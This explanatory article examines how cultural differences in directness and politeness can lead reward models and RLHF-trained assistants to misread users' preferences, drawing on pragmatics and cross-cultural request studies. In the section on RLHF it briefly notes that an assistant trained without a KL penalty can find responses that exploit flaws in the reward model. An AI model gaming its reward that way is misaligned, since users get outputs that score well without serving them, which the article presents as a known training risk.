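# How cultural differences in communication can mislead AI systems that infer people's preferences

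## Inferring preferences from what people say and do

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from signals such as a typed request, an example to copy, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rely on it because they have no direct access to what a person wants. Each estimate depends on an observation model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with a given preference is to produce a given signal. Developers sometimes write this assumption as a formula and sometimes leave it implicit in the training data. A mismatch between the assumption and how people actually behave is called misspecification. Culture can be one source of misspecification because communicative norms, the expectations a group shares about how to express a wish, can differ between groups. For example, groups may differ in how directly they expect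 people to ask or refuse.

Two users who each want a 1,000-word draft cut to 500 words may ask for it differently. One types "Cut it by half", and the other types "Perhaps it could be a little shorter". An assistant that takes both requests literally will return 500 words to the first user and perhaps 900 to the second. A third user might type the second user's exact words and actually want 900. The wording alone doesn't show which of these last two users wants the larger cut, but it would help to know how people around them usually ask for one.

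### From raw text to comparisons

An assistant learns to interpret such sentences over several stages of training. In pretraining, developers train a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The network learns grammar, facts and much about how people talk to one another, but it is not yet an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Web text also includes hedged requests and what people did in response, so a model may well absorb the norms of whoever wrote most of that text.

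In instruction tuning, the next stage, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, usually scoring it only on how well it predicts the response. Each pair therefore fixes one interpretation of its request. If the example response to "a little shorter" is a 900-word edit, the model is trained to read the phrase as asking for that edit. People wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples used for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly generated by models such as GPT-4o, so one model's interpretation of a phrase can pass to another.

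Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and the next stage relies on this. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better it is (an early one at Anthropic had an eight-point scale), but developers generally reduce the answer to a binary choice before training on it. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses. This matters a lot in the draft example, because the indirect user knows that the aim was 500 words, while a hired annotator has only the sentence and will interpret it by the norms he or she grew up with.

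### The Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. Developers usually take the instruction-tuned language model, give it an output layer that produces a single number, and train it to score the preferred responses higher. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

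Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The left-hand side is the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes none of them.

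The formula describes a person who gives each response a number and tends to pick the response with the higher one, with random slips that become rarer as the gap between the numbers widens. It also assumes that everyone gives the responses the same numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, including consistent orderings, a single scale of quality and no annotator effects, and notes that real preferences often violate them. For example, people can prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A if they focus on a different attribute in each pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local approximation to a messy process in which fatigue, task instructions and expertise also shape the labels, and Lambert finds that it often works well in practice.

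The formula has no term for how the annotator understood the prompt. In the draft example, suppose annotators see "Perhaps it could be a little shorter" with a 900-word edit and a 500-word edit, and 73% choose the 900-word edit. The fitted scores will put that edit about one point ahead, which accurately summarizes the annotators' choices even though the indirect user wanted the 500-word edit.

### From scores to a reply

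The next stage gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares Lambert's title, write the goal as

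$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the assistant under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the instruction-tuned model it started from, and the second term, with its strength set by $\tau$, penalises drifting away from that starting point. Without the penalty the assistant can find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. The penalty gives no protection against a norm that the annotators and the starting model share, since neither term then pulls against it.

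By 2026 RLHF is one component of a longer process. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and AI models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, in proportions that the leading labs do not publish. Lambert still attributes the shaping of style and hard-to-quantify preferences mainly to the preference stage. Developers can also produce comparisons automatically when a prompt contains a constraint that a program can verify, such as starting each sentence of a poem with the letter g. A program can check "Cut it by half" by counting words, but "A little shorter" gives no target to check against. Direct requests are therefore easier to turn into training data automatically than indirect ones, though how much this skews real assistants is an open question.

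When a user types a request, the software wraps it in a template that marks which text comes from the developer, which comes from the user and where the assistant's reply begins. The model then generates that reply. The recipes that Lambert describes contain no separate component that first estimates what the user wants and passes that estimate on. A model may reason in writing about what the user wants before it answers, but either way its reading of the request comes from the training just described and the rest of the conversation. If the indirect user mentioned a 500-word limit earlier, the ambiguity largely disappears.

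### Literal and intended meaning

Linguists and philosophers have studied this kind of ambiguity for decades in pragmatics, the field concerned with what speakers do with their words. The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) was the first to examine systematically how what a speaker means can differ from what the sentence means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks whether Barb is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers "I have to work". She means that she is not going, although she hasn't literally said so.

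Grice attributed Alan's success in understanding her to a cooperative principle, under which people contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Its four maxims are that speakers should be truthful, as informative as necessary, relevant and clear. A remark about work would be irrelevant unless it related to the party, so Alan takes it as an answer.

Related work going back to J. L. Austin separates the content of an utterance from its force, the act that the speaker performs with it. "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. These acts are called speech acts, and a speaker can perform one by performing another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of asking whether someone can pass the salt, which is literally a question about ability but is normally a request. An indirect request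 does not literally ask for the thing wanted, as when a guest says "It is cold in here" and hopes that someone will shut the window.

A user who wants a draft cut by half might say, "Perhaps it could be a little shorter." The user is phrasing a request as a tentative statement and understating how much to cut. An assistant may recognize the request and start editing but still cut too little.

Grice regarded his maxims as general rules of rational cooperation. If they were enough, a sufficiently capable assistant could work out what a speaker implies by reasoning alone, without knowing local custom. Wayne Davis, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone object that this style of reasoning also predicts implications that people don't hear. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, supposedly because the speaker would otherwise have made the stronger claim. By the same logic, it should suggest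 that it is false that several do, but nobody hears it that way. Davis proposes instead that communities have conventions for implying things, which speakers learn from earlier speakers much as they learn vocabulary.

Some of these conventions are very widely shared. In every language linguists have examined, they have found that people take "some" to imply "not all", whereas common metaphors differ from one language to another. Understatement is probably widely shared too, but cultures could differ in when people use it and how strong a wish "a little" can express. If Davis is right, an assistant has to learn those differences from examples.

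An AI system can also read too much into what people say. Someone who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" may be expressing a hope without making a suggestion. Similarly, an assistant that halves every draft when asked to make it "a little shorter" will cut too much for someone who meant the phrase literally.

The usual explanation for why people understate wishes they care about is face, the public self-image that people protect for themselves and for others. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built an influential theory of politeness on it. eLanguages' *social interaction and face* describes two kinds of face in the theory. Positive face is the wish to be liked and to have others share one's wants, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A blunt request threatens the hearer's negative face, while blunt criticism of a text threatens its author's positive face. Hedging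 reduces both threats but makes the message less clear, so politeness regularly conflicts with Grice's maxims. Brown and Levinson hold that politeness rests on face in all cultures and that only the details differ, but other scholars dispute whether the theory applies so widely.

### Values, language competence and conventions

Suppose a survey found that users in one country were less happy with an assistant's edits than users in another. The two populations might have different values. For example, people in the first country may want edits that leave more of the original intact. Or the model might handle their language poorly, mistaking the word for "half" or writing clumsy sentences. Or they might want the same edits as everyone else, and write in a language the model handles well, but follow different conventions for saying what they want. The subject here is this last possibility, a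 difference in communicative norms.

The distinction matters because it changes what an assistant should do. A good assistant gives the two populations different drafts when their values differ, but the same draft when they only use different words to ask for the same thing. A developer who mistakes a difference in conventions for a difference in values, and concludes that people in the first country like light edits, will build that mistake into the product and may describe it as cultural adaptation.

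These categories overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts knowing what sentences conventionally imply as a crucial part of linguistic competence, and researchers on second-language learning came to recognise that students need more than grammar and literal meaning to become fully proficient. "Language competence" here therefore means only vocabulary, grammar and literal meaning. Values and conventions overlap too, since someone who hedges out of courtesy may also want a courteous reply. The clearest cases hold the language fixed, as in the draft example, where both users write plain English that any current assistant can parse.

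### Why the error is hard to see

The indirect user's wish for 500 words appears nowhere in the data. A developer can store only a sentence, a reply and perhaps a choice between replies. Liu and colleagues note that the reward is never observed directly and has to be inferred from comparisons. Even a comparison shows only which reply was preferred. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), standard training fits the preference label without capturing which considerations decided it or how much each one counted. The indirect user therefore leaves the same record as someone who wanted a light trim, and the misreading looks like an ordinary preference. More data of the same kind may not help, because a system that applies Bayes' rule with the wrong observation model can grow more confident in the wrong answer.

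The error can also look like noise. If half the annotators take "a little shorter" to mean a large cut, the other half take it literally, and each half chooses accordingly, the pooled choices split evenly and the fitted gap between the two edits falls to zero, as if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a more general result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators are of different types, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the distribution of preferences among them, and rankings of three or more responses are needed. In the draft example, rankings could show that two groups of annotators differ, but not whether the groups want different things or read the prompt differently. Such facts, which affect a judgement but are missing from the data the model learns from, are known as hidden context.

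Routine testing is unlikely to expose the problem. Developers commonly test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, and if the same pool of annotators made those comparisons, the test reflects the same norms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth, unlike labels in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgements under instructions, time pressure and a cultural context. To catch a misreading, a researcher needs evidence of what people want that does not depend on how they express it. The simplest way to get it is to assign the goal first, for instance by telling participants that the draft must be cut to 500 words and letting them ask for the cut however they like. A 900-word reply is then a measurable failure, however the request was worded.

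## How directness and politeness vary between and within populations

The two users with a 1,000-word draft want the same cut but word the request differently. An assistant would interpret them better if it knew who tends to hedge. Since the 1970s, linguists and psychologists have tested whether directness differs between nations. They have found real differences between populations, but many of these appear only in some settings or towards some listeners, and several contradict the popular stereotype that East Asians hint and Americans say what they mean.

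### Brown and Levinson's theory

Much of this research starts from the theory in Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They studied Tamil in south India, Tzeltal in a Mayan community in Mexico, and British and American English, and found close parallels in how speakers of these unrelated languages build polite sentences. Their explanation begins with the face-threatening act, meaning anything a speaker does that threatens positive or negative face, as a request does. Before speaking, a person judges how serious the threat is:

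$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $W_x$ is the weight of the act $x$, $D$ is the social distance between speaker $S$ and hearer $H$, $P$ is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how large an imposition the act counts as in that culture. Borrowing a pen from a close friend scores low on all three. Asking a new boss for a month's leave scores high on all three. The heavier the act, the more cautious the strategy a speaker should choose, from the top of this list to the bottom:

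| Strategy | Asking a colleague to shorten a draft |
|---|---|
| Bald, on record | "Cut it by half." |
| Positive politeness (stresses closeness or approval) | "Great draft! Let's get it down to half." |
| Negative politeness (respects the hearer's freedom) | "Sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly cut it by half?" |
| Off record (a hint the speaker could disown) | "The editor does like things short." |
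| Not asking at all | |

Only the hint and the silence obscure how much to cut. Compliments, apologies and "could you possibly" leave "by half" intact, so a very polite request can still be very clear. "Perhaps it could be a little shorter" is harder to interpret because it softens the amount as well as the request.

The theory allows societies to differ in how distant strangers feel, how much power a boss holds and which requests count as large, and therefore in how often people need the cautious strategies. In principle it is an observation model, since it predicts wording from what a person wants and whom they are addressing. But its formula has no agreed units, so nobody can use it directly to calculate a prediction.

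### Objections from Japanese and Chinese

The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers attend less to their own freedom of action than to their place among other people. Japanese speakers commonly say "yoroshiku onegaishimasu", roughly "please treat me well", when they meet someone. As a request, this imposes on a stranger and should threaten negative face. Japanese speakers hear it as courteous because it acknowledges that the speaker will depend on the other person. They must also choose between plainer and more formal verb endings even when remarking on what day it is, which poses no obvious threat to face.

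Sachiko Ide developed the same point in 1989 under the name *wakimae*, usually translated as discernment. Song (2014), in *Politeness in Korea and America*, contrasts discernment, which follows rules set by social position and the language, with strategic politeness, which a speaker chooses to reach a goal. Song places Korean on the discernment side. To show respect, a Korean speaker has to combine honorific nouns, verbs and suffixes, and leaving one out can sound rude or sarcastic. Korean speakers can still choose how direct to be. *The role of linguistic indirectness and honorifics in achieving linguistic politeness*, an analysis of requests by 50 native speakers, reports that Koreans adjust honorifics and directness together. A Korean sentence can therefore be both direct and deferential, and an English translation that drops the honorifics will keep only the directness.

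In 1990, Yueguo Gu used Chinese examples to argue that offers and invitations do not work as Brown and Levinson's theory says. Under the theory, pressing a guest to stay for dinner limits the guest's freedom. In Gu's account, a Chinese host who insists is being polite, and the guest's first refusals are an expected part of the exchange, much as in the Iranian custom of taarof. Gu also thought the theory treated politeness too much as a matter of personal tactics, when society penalizes people who neglect it.

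Defenders of the theory have answered some of these criticisms. Brown and Levinson had already allowed that the content of face varies between cultures. Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato argued in 2004 that power and distance can explain Japanese honorifics, since a high-ranking listener adds weight to anything one says, even a remark about the day. Geoffrey Leech concluded in 2007 that East and West differ in degree. Dimitrova-Galaczi's *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* attributes some of the dispute to confusion between the everyday and technical meanings of politeness. *Toward a Performative Understanding of Politeness* (Rudick and McGeough, 2019) reviews other objections, unrelated to Asia, to how the theory handles speakers' intentions, Grice's cooperative principle and the concept of face.

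Where a language makes a polite form more or less obligatory, the form carries information about the relationship and very little about how much the speaker wants something. For example, an honorific ending on a Korean user's request is not evidence that the user wants it only weakly.

### Wording a request

The largest early comparison was the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper reported in a 1989 book. Students in several countries read short dialogues with a line missing and wrote what they would say. Half the dialogues called for a request, such as asking a roommate to clean the kitchen, and half for an apology. Researchers call this method a discourse completion task, and Rossi, Floyd and Enfield write in *Recruitments and pragmatic typology* that it unifies this whole research tradition.

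Coders sorted the requests into direct forms ("Close the door"), conventionally indirect forms ("Could you close the door?") and hints ("It's very cold here"). Speakers of Argentinian Spanish were the most direct, followed by speakers of Hebrew. Canadian French and German speakers were in the middle, and Australian English speakers were the least direct. Conventionally indirect forms were the most common in all five groups, and hints were rare. Apologies varied less than requests. In the languages compared, speakers mostly apologized explicitly and admitted responsibility.

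Song gave the same kind of questionnaire, with 15 situations, to 20 American students and 40 Korean students in Seoul, who all wrote their requests in English. Direct forms made up 37.7% of the Koreans' requests and 20.7% of the Americans'. Song thinks limited English explains part of this difference, and notes that the Koreans often added "please" to a command, perhaps as a substitute for honorifics. The result is probably weak evidence of how the same students would ask in Korean. But it matters for AI systems that people address in a second language, because a user's bluntness in English may come from knowing few phrases.

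The situation made a larger difference than the group. Among the Koreans, the share of requests that were direct ranged from 12.5% when borrowing something from a friend or a professor to 60% when asking the time. Among the Americans, it ranged from zero when borrowing a friend's notebook to 60% when ordering coffee. These percentages are rough because each situation had only 20 or 40 answers, but both ranges are far wider than the 17-point gap between the groups.

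Indirect requests are also not always more polite than direct ones. *First order and second order indirectness in Korean and Chinese* (Chen and Wang, 2021) reviews earlier work that found no straightforward relationship between indirectness and politeness in English, Hebrew, Polish or Korean. Directness can express sincerity in Chinese, closeness in Hebrew and warmth in Polish. A system that treated blunt messages as a sign of irritation would misread many friendly ones.

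In Song's data, the share of hints was only 1.1% for the Koreans and 3.3% for the Americans, which may be the most encouraging result in these questionnaires for preference inference. All of these coding schemes count "Could you cut this by half?" as indirect, though it makes clear what the person wants. However, the coding does not capture understatement, so "Could you make this a little shorter?" goes into the same category even if the person wants a large cut. Questionnaires also record what people think they would say, which may be tidier than what they do say.

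Listeners in different communities can draw different conclusions from the same kind of answer. The best-known case comes from Elinor Keenan's fieldwork in a Malagasy-speaking village in Madagascar, published in 1976. Villagers regularly gave less information than a questioner wanted. Someone who knew where his mother was might reply that she was either in the house or at the market. By Grice's maxims, such an answer suggests that the speaker doesn't know which. The villagers did not draw that conclusion, because they expected people to hold information back. According to Keenan, people withheld information because news was scarce in a small village and gave status to whoever had it, and because they were wary of taking responsibility for a definite claim.

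This was one researcher's description of one community, with no counts, and villagers did share information that anyone could easily get. Keenan had also reported in 1974 that men in the community valued indirect speech and avoided open confrontation, while women criticised, scolded and haggled openly, and men relied on them to do it. A system that learned from the men that Malagasy speakers are indirect would misread the women.

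### Koreans and Americans

Psychologists have mostly measured indirectness by asking people about it. In 1997 Thomas Holtgraves published a questionnaire measuring how indirectly people speak and how much they look for indirect meanings in what others say. One item reads, "Most of what I say can be taken at face value." Students in Seoul, who answered in Korean, scored higher on both parts than American students.

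Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025), in *Choosing One's Words*, gave the questionnaire to 56 American and 32 Korean students at a Texas university and found no overall difference. The Koreans had lived in the United States for 4.4 years on average and answered in English, and Berrios and colleagues think this may explain the change. The sample was also small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Either way, an average taken in Seoul is a poor guide to how a Korean living in Texas communicates. The Americans scored higher for looking for hidden meanings (4.63 out of 7) than for using them (3.53).

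In *Conversing Across Cultures* (2003), Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues reported four studies of whether the gap depends on setting. They expected Americans to be less indirect at work because of a belief that personal relations should stay out of business. They trace this belief to Calvinist Protestantism. Earlier work by members of the team had found it stronger among European Americans than among Mexican Americans, and among Americans raised Presbyterian or Methodist than among those raised Catholic.

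One of the studies comes close to the test proposed in the previous section, in which the researcher knows the intended message independently of the words. The researchers took a kindly worded note that an American had written to report a poor performance review, in which the ratings averaged 3.14 out of 9. They asked 161 American, Chinese and Korean business students to reconstruct the ratings from the note, which they presented either as a work evaluation or as a friend's account of a personality test. The Americans guessed 6.24 in the work version and 5.86 in the other, so they missed more of the criticism at work. The Chinese guessed 6.44 and 6.38 and the Koreans 6.0 and 6.26, but no difference between nationalities was reliable. Every group overestimated the ratings by around three points. The comparison may have favoured the Americans, because an American wrote the note and others translated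 it, but the softened wording misled them almost as badly as it misled the Chinese and Koreans.

Two of the other studies used Holtgraves's questionnaire and had people answer about one specific person whom they met only at work or only outside it. In the larger, 82 European American and 137 East Asian undergraduates at an American university gave these averages:

| | At work | Outside work |
|---|---|---|
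| European Americans | 2.94 | 3.72 |
| East Asians | 3.74 | 3.61 |

The two groups differed by 0.80 points at work and by a statistically negligible 0.11 points outside it, where the Americans scored slightly higher. The Americans' scores shifted by 0.78 points between settings, about as much as the two groups differed at work. A study of American, Korean and Chinese business students found the same pattern.

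The last study surveyed only Thai employees of two American companies in Thailand, who described themselves as equally fluent in Thai and English. The researchers randomly assigned each person a Thai or English version of the questionnaire. Among the 151 who replied, those given the English version reported less indirectness at work than outside it, as Americans did, while those given the Thai version reported equal levels in both settings. Fewer people returned the English version (54% against 83%), which weakens the comparison somewhat. Still, a bilingual person may follow different norms depending on the language of the conversation, which an assistant can observe directly.

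Except for the rating task, all of this evidence comes from people describing themselves. Studies of how people treat a particular listener give a different and rather firmer result. In *More Than Words*, Ambady, Koo and colleagues (1996) examined both words and nonverbal behaviour in Korea and the United States, using the variables of Brown and Levinson's formula. Koreans changed their politeness strategies according to whether they were speaking to a boss, a peer or a subordinate, while Americans changed theirs mainly according to what they had to say. Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang had reported in 1992 that a listener's status affected Koreans more than Americans.

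Moon, Uskul and Weick (2018), in *Cultural Differences in Politeness as a Function of Status Relations*, tested whether the gap in politeness between Koreans and Britons depends on the reader's status. They had 128 Korean and 92 British students write an email turning down a request from someone senior or junior to them. The researchers timed the writing, and raters scored each email's politeness. Korean students wrote more politely and took longer when the reader was senior, while British students treated both readers alike. On these two measures together, the reader's status accounted for 27% of the variation among Koreans and 1% among the British. Nationality accounted for 22% of the variation when the reader was senior and a statistically insignificant 3% when the reader was junior.

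The politeness scores have a weakness because Korean and British judges rated their own compatriots' emails, and only one bilingual judge rated both sets. The writing times, which do not have this problem, followed the same pattern. An assistant that helps a Korean student answer email would do better to find out who the reader is than to make every message more formal.

Grouping Koreans with their neighbours is also a problem, because Korean and Chinese students adjusted their directness differently depending on how well they knew the listener. Chen and Wang gave 45 Korean and 44 Chinese students eight situations that called for an opinion, such as what they thought of a boring conference or a date's appearance. The Koreans gave 42 indirect answers to strangers and 71 to acquaintances, while the Chinese students gave 30 and 19. In interviews, Koreans called it selfish to be too blunt with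 an acquaintance, and Chinese students called it slick to be indirect with one. With friends, the Chinese students were more indirect than with acquaintances, while the Koreans barely changed. How well the speakers knew each other had a modest effect on directness in both groups (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was at most 0.24), and power and imposition had no reliable effect.

In the interviews, students also said they were cautious because they worried that the roommate asking about the conference might know its organiser and pass the remark on, a possibility the scenarios never mentioned. Someone who read only the evasive answers could easily have concluded that the students had no strong opinion.

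### Requests and thanks at home

Questionnaires tend to pick situations in which politeness is at stake. To see how people get help when nobody has set them a task, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, used video of everyday life among family, friends and neighbours. They analysed 1,100 occasions on which someone asked for or visibly needed immediate help, such as passing a knife. The recordings covered eight languages: Cha'palaa in Ecuador, Siwu in Ghana, Murrinhpatha in northern Australia, Lao, Italian, Polish, Russian and English.

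These occasions came up every 2.3 minutes on average, and people helped about seven times as often as they refused. They needed help much more often while cooking or doing housework than while talking. Once the researchers controlled for activity and the number of people present, language and culture made no reliable difference.

People also refused in similar ways across languages. Of 90 refusals, 63% consisted of a reason alone, such as "I'm busy", and only 18% contained a "no" or its equivalent, a share that did not exceed a third in any language. Turning down a party by saying only that you have to work, as Barb does, is therefore ordinary in places as far apart as Laos and Ecuador. This evidence of similarity is weaker than the evidence for the overall pattern, because each language contributed only 6 to 19 refusals, so a sizeable difference between cultures could have gone undetected.

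Rossi and colleagues did find some variation. Murrinhpatha speakers ignored requests more often than average, possibly to cope with persistent demands. English and Italian speakers more often answered "yes" or "sure" before helping. The researchers link this to a habit of phrasing requests as questions ("Can you bring me a knife?"), whereas speakers of most of the other languages use commands. The Western speakers were therefore less direct in these everyday requests, which fits the Australian and American results from the questionnaires.

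*Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) examined what people did after getting what they had asked for. They said thanks or showed appreciation in some other way after 51 of 928 granted requests, or 5.5%. English speakers did so 14.5% of the time, and Italians about as often. Speakers of Cha'palaa, which has no conventional phrase for "thank you", did so in none of 96 cases. The relative difference is large, but even English speakers showed no appreciation after about six in seven granted requests. In a setting like this, silence is very weak evidence that someone is dissatisfied.

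The two studies come from one project and share its recordings, so they do not independently confirm each other. They cover small favours between people who know each other well. The researchers deliberately left out formal settings and institutions, where the East–West comparisons found their largest gaps. There is also some evidence of similarities between cultures outside the home. *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies* reports that American, Japanese and Korean students all named direct ways of influencing someone as their first choice and indirect ways as a last resort. Differences in power predicted which strategies they reported using.

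### From national averages to one user

Popular advice on communicating across cultures often relies on a scheme by the anthropologist Edward T. Hall. It distinguishes high-context cultures, where people leave much of the meaning to the setting and shared knowledge, from low-context cultures, where they put it into words. Writers usually place Japan, Korea and China at the high end and Germany and the United States at the low end. Peter Cardon, who reviewed the business-communication literature in 2008, found that Hall had never explained how he arrived at his ranking and that later research gave it little support. The scheme also does not account for the results above, in which the same Americans are more or less indirect depending on whether they are thinking of a colleague.

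Even an accurate national average is weak evidence about any one person. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring an individual's traits from group data the ecological fallacy, and Geert Hofstede, whose country scores for individualism many of these studies cite, warned that the scores describe societies, not individuals. Gudykunst et al., in *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values*, cite the view that people share the broad design of their culture but do not all understand its rules in the same way. Student data from Sanchez-Burks and colleagues support this. People who scored higher on collectivism, the trait usually used to explain East Asian indirectness, reported more indirectness, but the correlation was 0.13, which explains less than 2% of the variation between individuals.

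The same data allow a rough estimate of how well nationality predicts indirectness. At work, the group averages differed by 0.80 points, and the reported test statistics imply that individuals typically differed from their own group's average by about 1.2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen East Asian student would report more indirectness at work than a randomly chosen American about two times in three. A system that guessed from nationality alone which of the two was more indirect would be wrong about a third of the time at work, and outside work it would do little better than chance.

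British and American readers share a language but can still differ over the meaning of a word as common as "quite". The evidence supports some assumptions about cultural differences better than others. Koreans' greater sensitivity to a listener's status has the best support, because three studies over 26 years found it using different tasks. English speakers' habit of phrasing requests as questions appears in both questionnaires and video, but knowing this helps a system little, because "could you" does not hide what the person wants. The broad claim that East Asians are more indirect has much weaker support. A developer using this research would do best to start with the setting and the relationship, then consider the language of the conversation, and give nationality so little weight that a few messages from the user could override it.

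The relationship between speaker and listener is hard to define when the listener is an AI assistant. The listener's rank produced the largest national difference in these studies, and a chatbot has no obvious rank.

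## Whether people keep these conventions when they address a machine

Brown and Levinson's formula suggests that people would be blunt with a chatbot, because it has no power over them and no public image to protect. If users everywhere behaved this way, both users with the 1,000-word draft would type "Cut it by half", and most of the error would disappear. The gap between Koreans and Britons might shrink too, since Moon and colleagues found that nationality made little difference to emails written to a junior reader, and many users may see a chatbot as a junior. The opposing view, called Computers Are Social Actors, goes back to work by Clifford Nass and colleagues in 1994. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises it as the view that people apply social rules to machines.

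### Blunt messages that still need interpreting

Most messages to current chatbots are blunt. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on the Claude website from April and May 2026. They used an Anthropic tool that labels conversations with a language model and shows researchers only totals. It labelled the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, and rude or deferential in the rest. These figures have no human baseline, and people are often blunt with each other too, as the recordings of home life showed.

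A blunt message can still leave a lot unsaid. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. The proportion of requests with "please", thanks or similar markers fell from 16.2% to 10.9%, yet indirect requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. Both changes were possible because their category of indirect requests includes courteous questions ("Can you translate this song?"), fragments ("translate song") and song lyrics pasted in with no instruction. Courteous questions fell from 83 to 51, while fragments and pasted text rose from 80 to 164.

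Among prompts that set a task, the share that left the action unstated rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. Some of these were follow-ups such as "Try again", but the share also rose among opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. The rise could also have come from the many new users ChatGPT gained over those two years, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

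In the draft example, the indirect user might drop "perhaps" and "a little" and type only "shorter". This request is blunt, but the assistant still has to guess how much to cut. The error caused by cultural differences would shrink if everyone typed the same fragment and meant the same thing by it, but an English-only sample cannot show whether they do.

### Experiments with robots and a cooking assistant

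How people address a machine depends heavily on the task. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018), 49 people recruited near a university each gave three orders to a small wheeled robot, which a hidden person operated. Some ordered food from it, and others told it which towers of cans to knock over. On average, participants ordering food phrased 75% of their requests indirectly, such as "Could I get a coke?", compared with 16% for participants choosing towers.

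Participants seem to have applied their restaurant habits to the robot, but they didn't think they owed it courtesy, since they rated direct commands as equally appropriate in both settings. If habits carry over with the setting, then customers in a country with different ordering habits should also word their orders to a robot waiter differently. This is an inference, because Williams and colleagues did not compare cultures.

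People spoke much more bluntly to a factory-style robot. In *Do we mitigate face-threatening acts even when communicating with faceless robotic arms?*, Coelho, Sanchez-Stockhammer and colleagues (2026) had 13 native German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf, seven with a robotic arm and six with one another. Direct forms such as "Let go" made up 62.8% of the 327 utterances the researchers counted as directives to the robot, and 20.8% of the 72 between people.

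That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because more than half of the directives between people were questions such as "What should I do now?" Without those questions, 79% of directives to the robot were direct, compared with 47% between people. The robot could also say very little and may have needed more step-by-step instruction. Still, participants used the bare infinitive, the form found on German prohibition signs, 47 times with the robot and never with a person. They hinted in only five of the 327 utterances to the robot, compared with 12 of the 72 between people. They did keep some courtesy towards the robot, saying "please" to it seven times and never to one another.

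People who speak the same language also differ a great deal. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed 30 conversations in which native English speakers from Britain and the United States cooked a recipe with help from a chat assistant, which was again operated by a person. Sixteen participants were terse and typed things like "next". Six asked many questions with some courtesy. Seven were consistently polite, thanking the assistant and reassuring it when it apologised, and one was even more courteous and apologised to the assistant. The polite participants sometimes hinted that they wanted the next instruction, with messages such as "I'm ready for the next step".

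Elsweiler and colleagues sorted participants by style and did not compare the two nationalities, although they cite research showing that "please" is more routine in British requests than in American ones. A further 18,000 conversations in the paper were simulations between two language models, so they are not evidence of how people write.

These three experiments are all small, and none compares cultures. Together they make it plausible that some conventions carry over to machines, most clearly in settings where people already have a familiar script to follow, and that many people drop them when the machine seems like a tool. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 participants used more politeness markers when talking to ChatGPT than when typing to it, so results from typed chat may understate how polite people are to voice assistants.

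### Giving every culture the same conversation partner

Comparing how people communicate across cultures is difficult partly because each speaker's behavior affects the other's. If customers in Seoul and Chicago order differently, the reason may be that the waiters behave differently. Researchers can control for this with a robot, which can speak several languages and deliver a line the same way every time.

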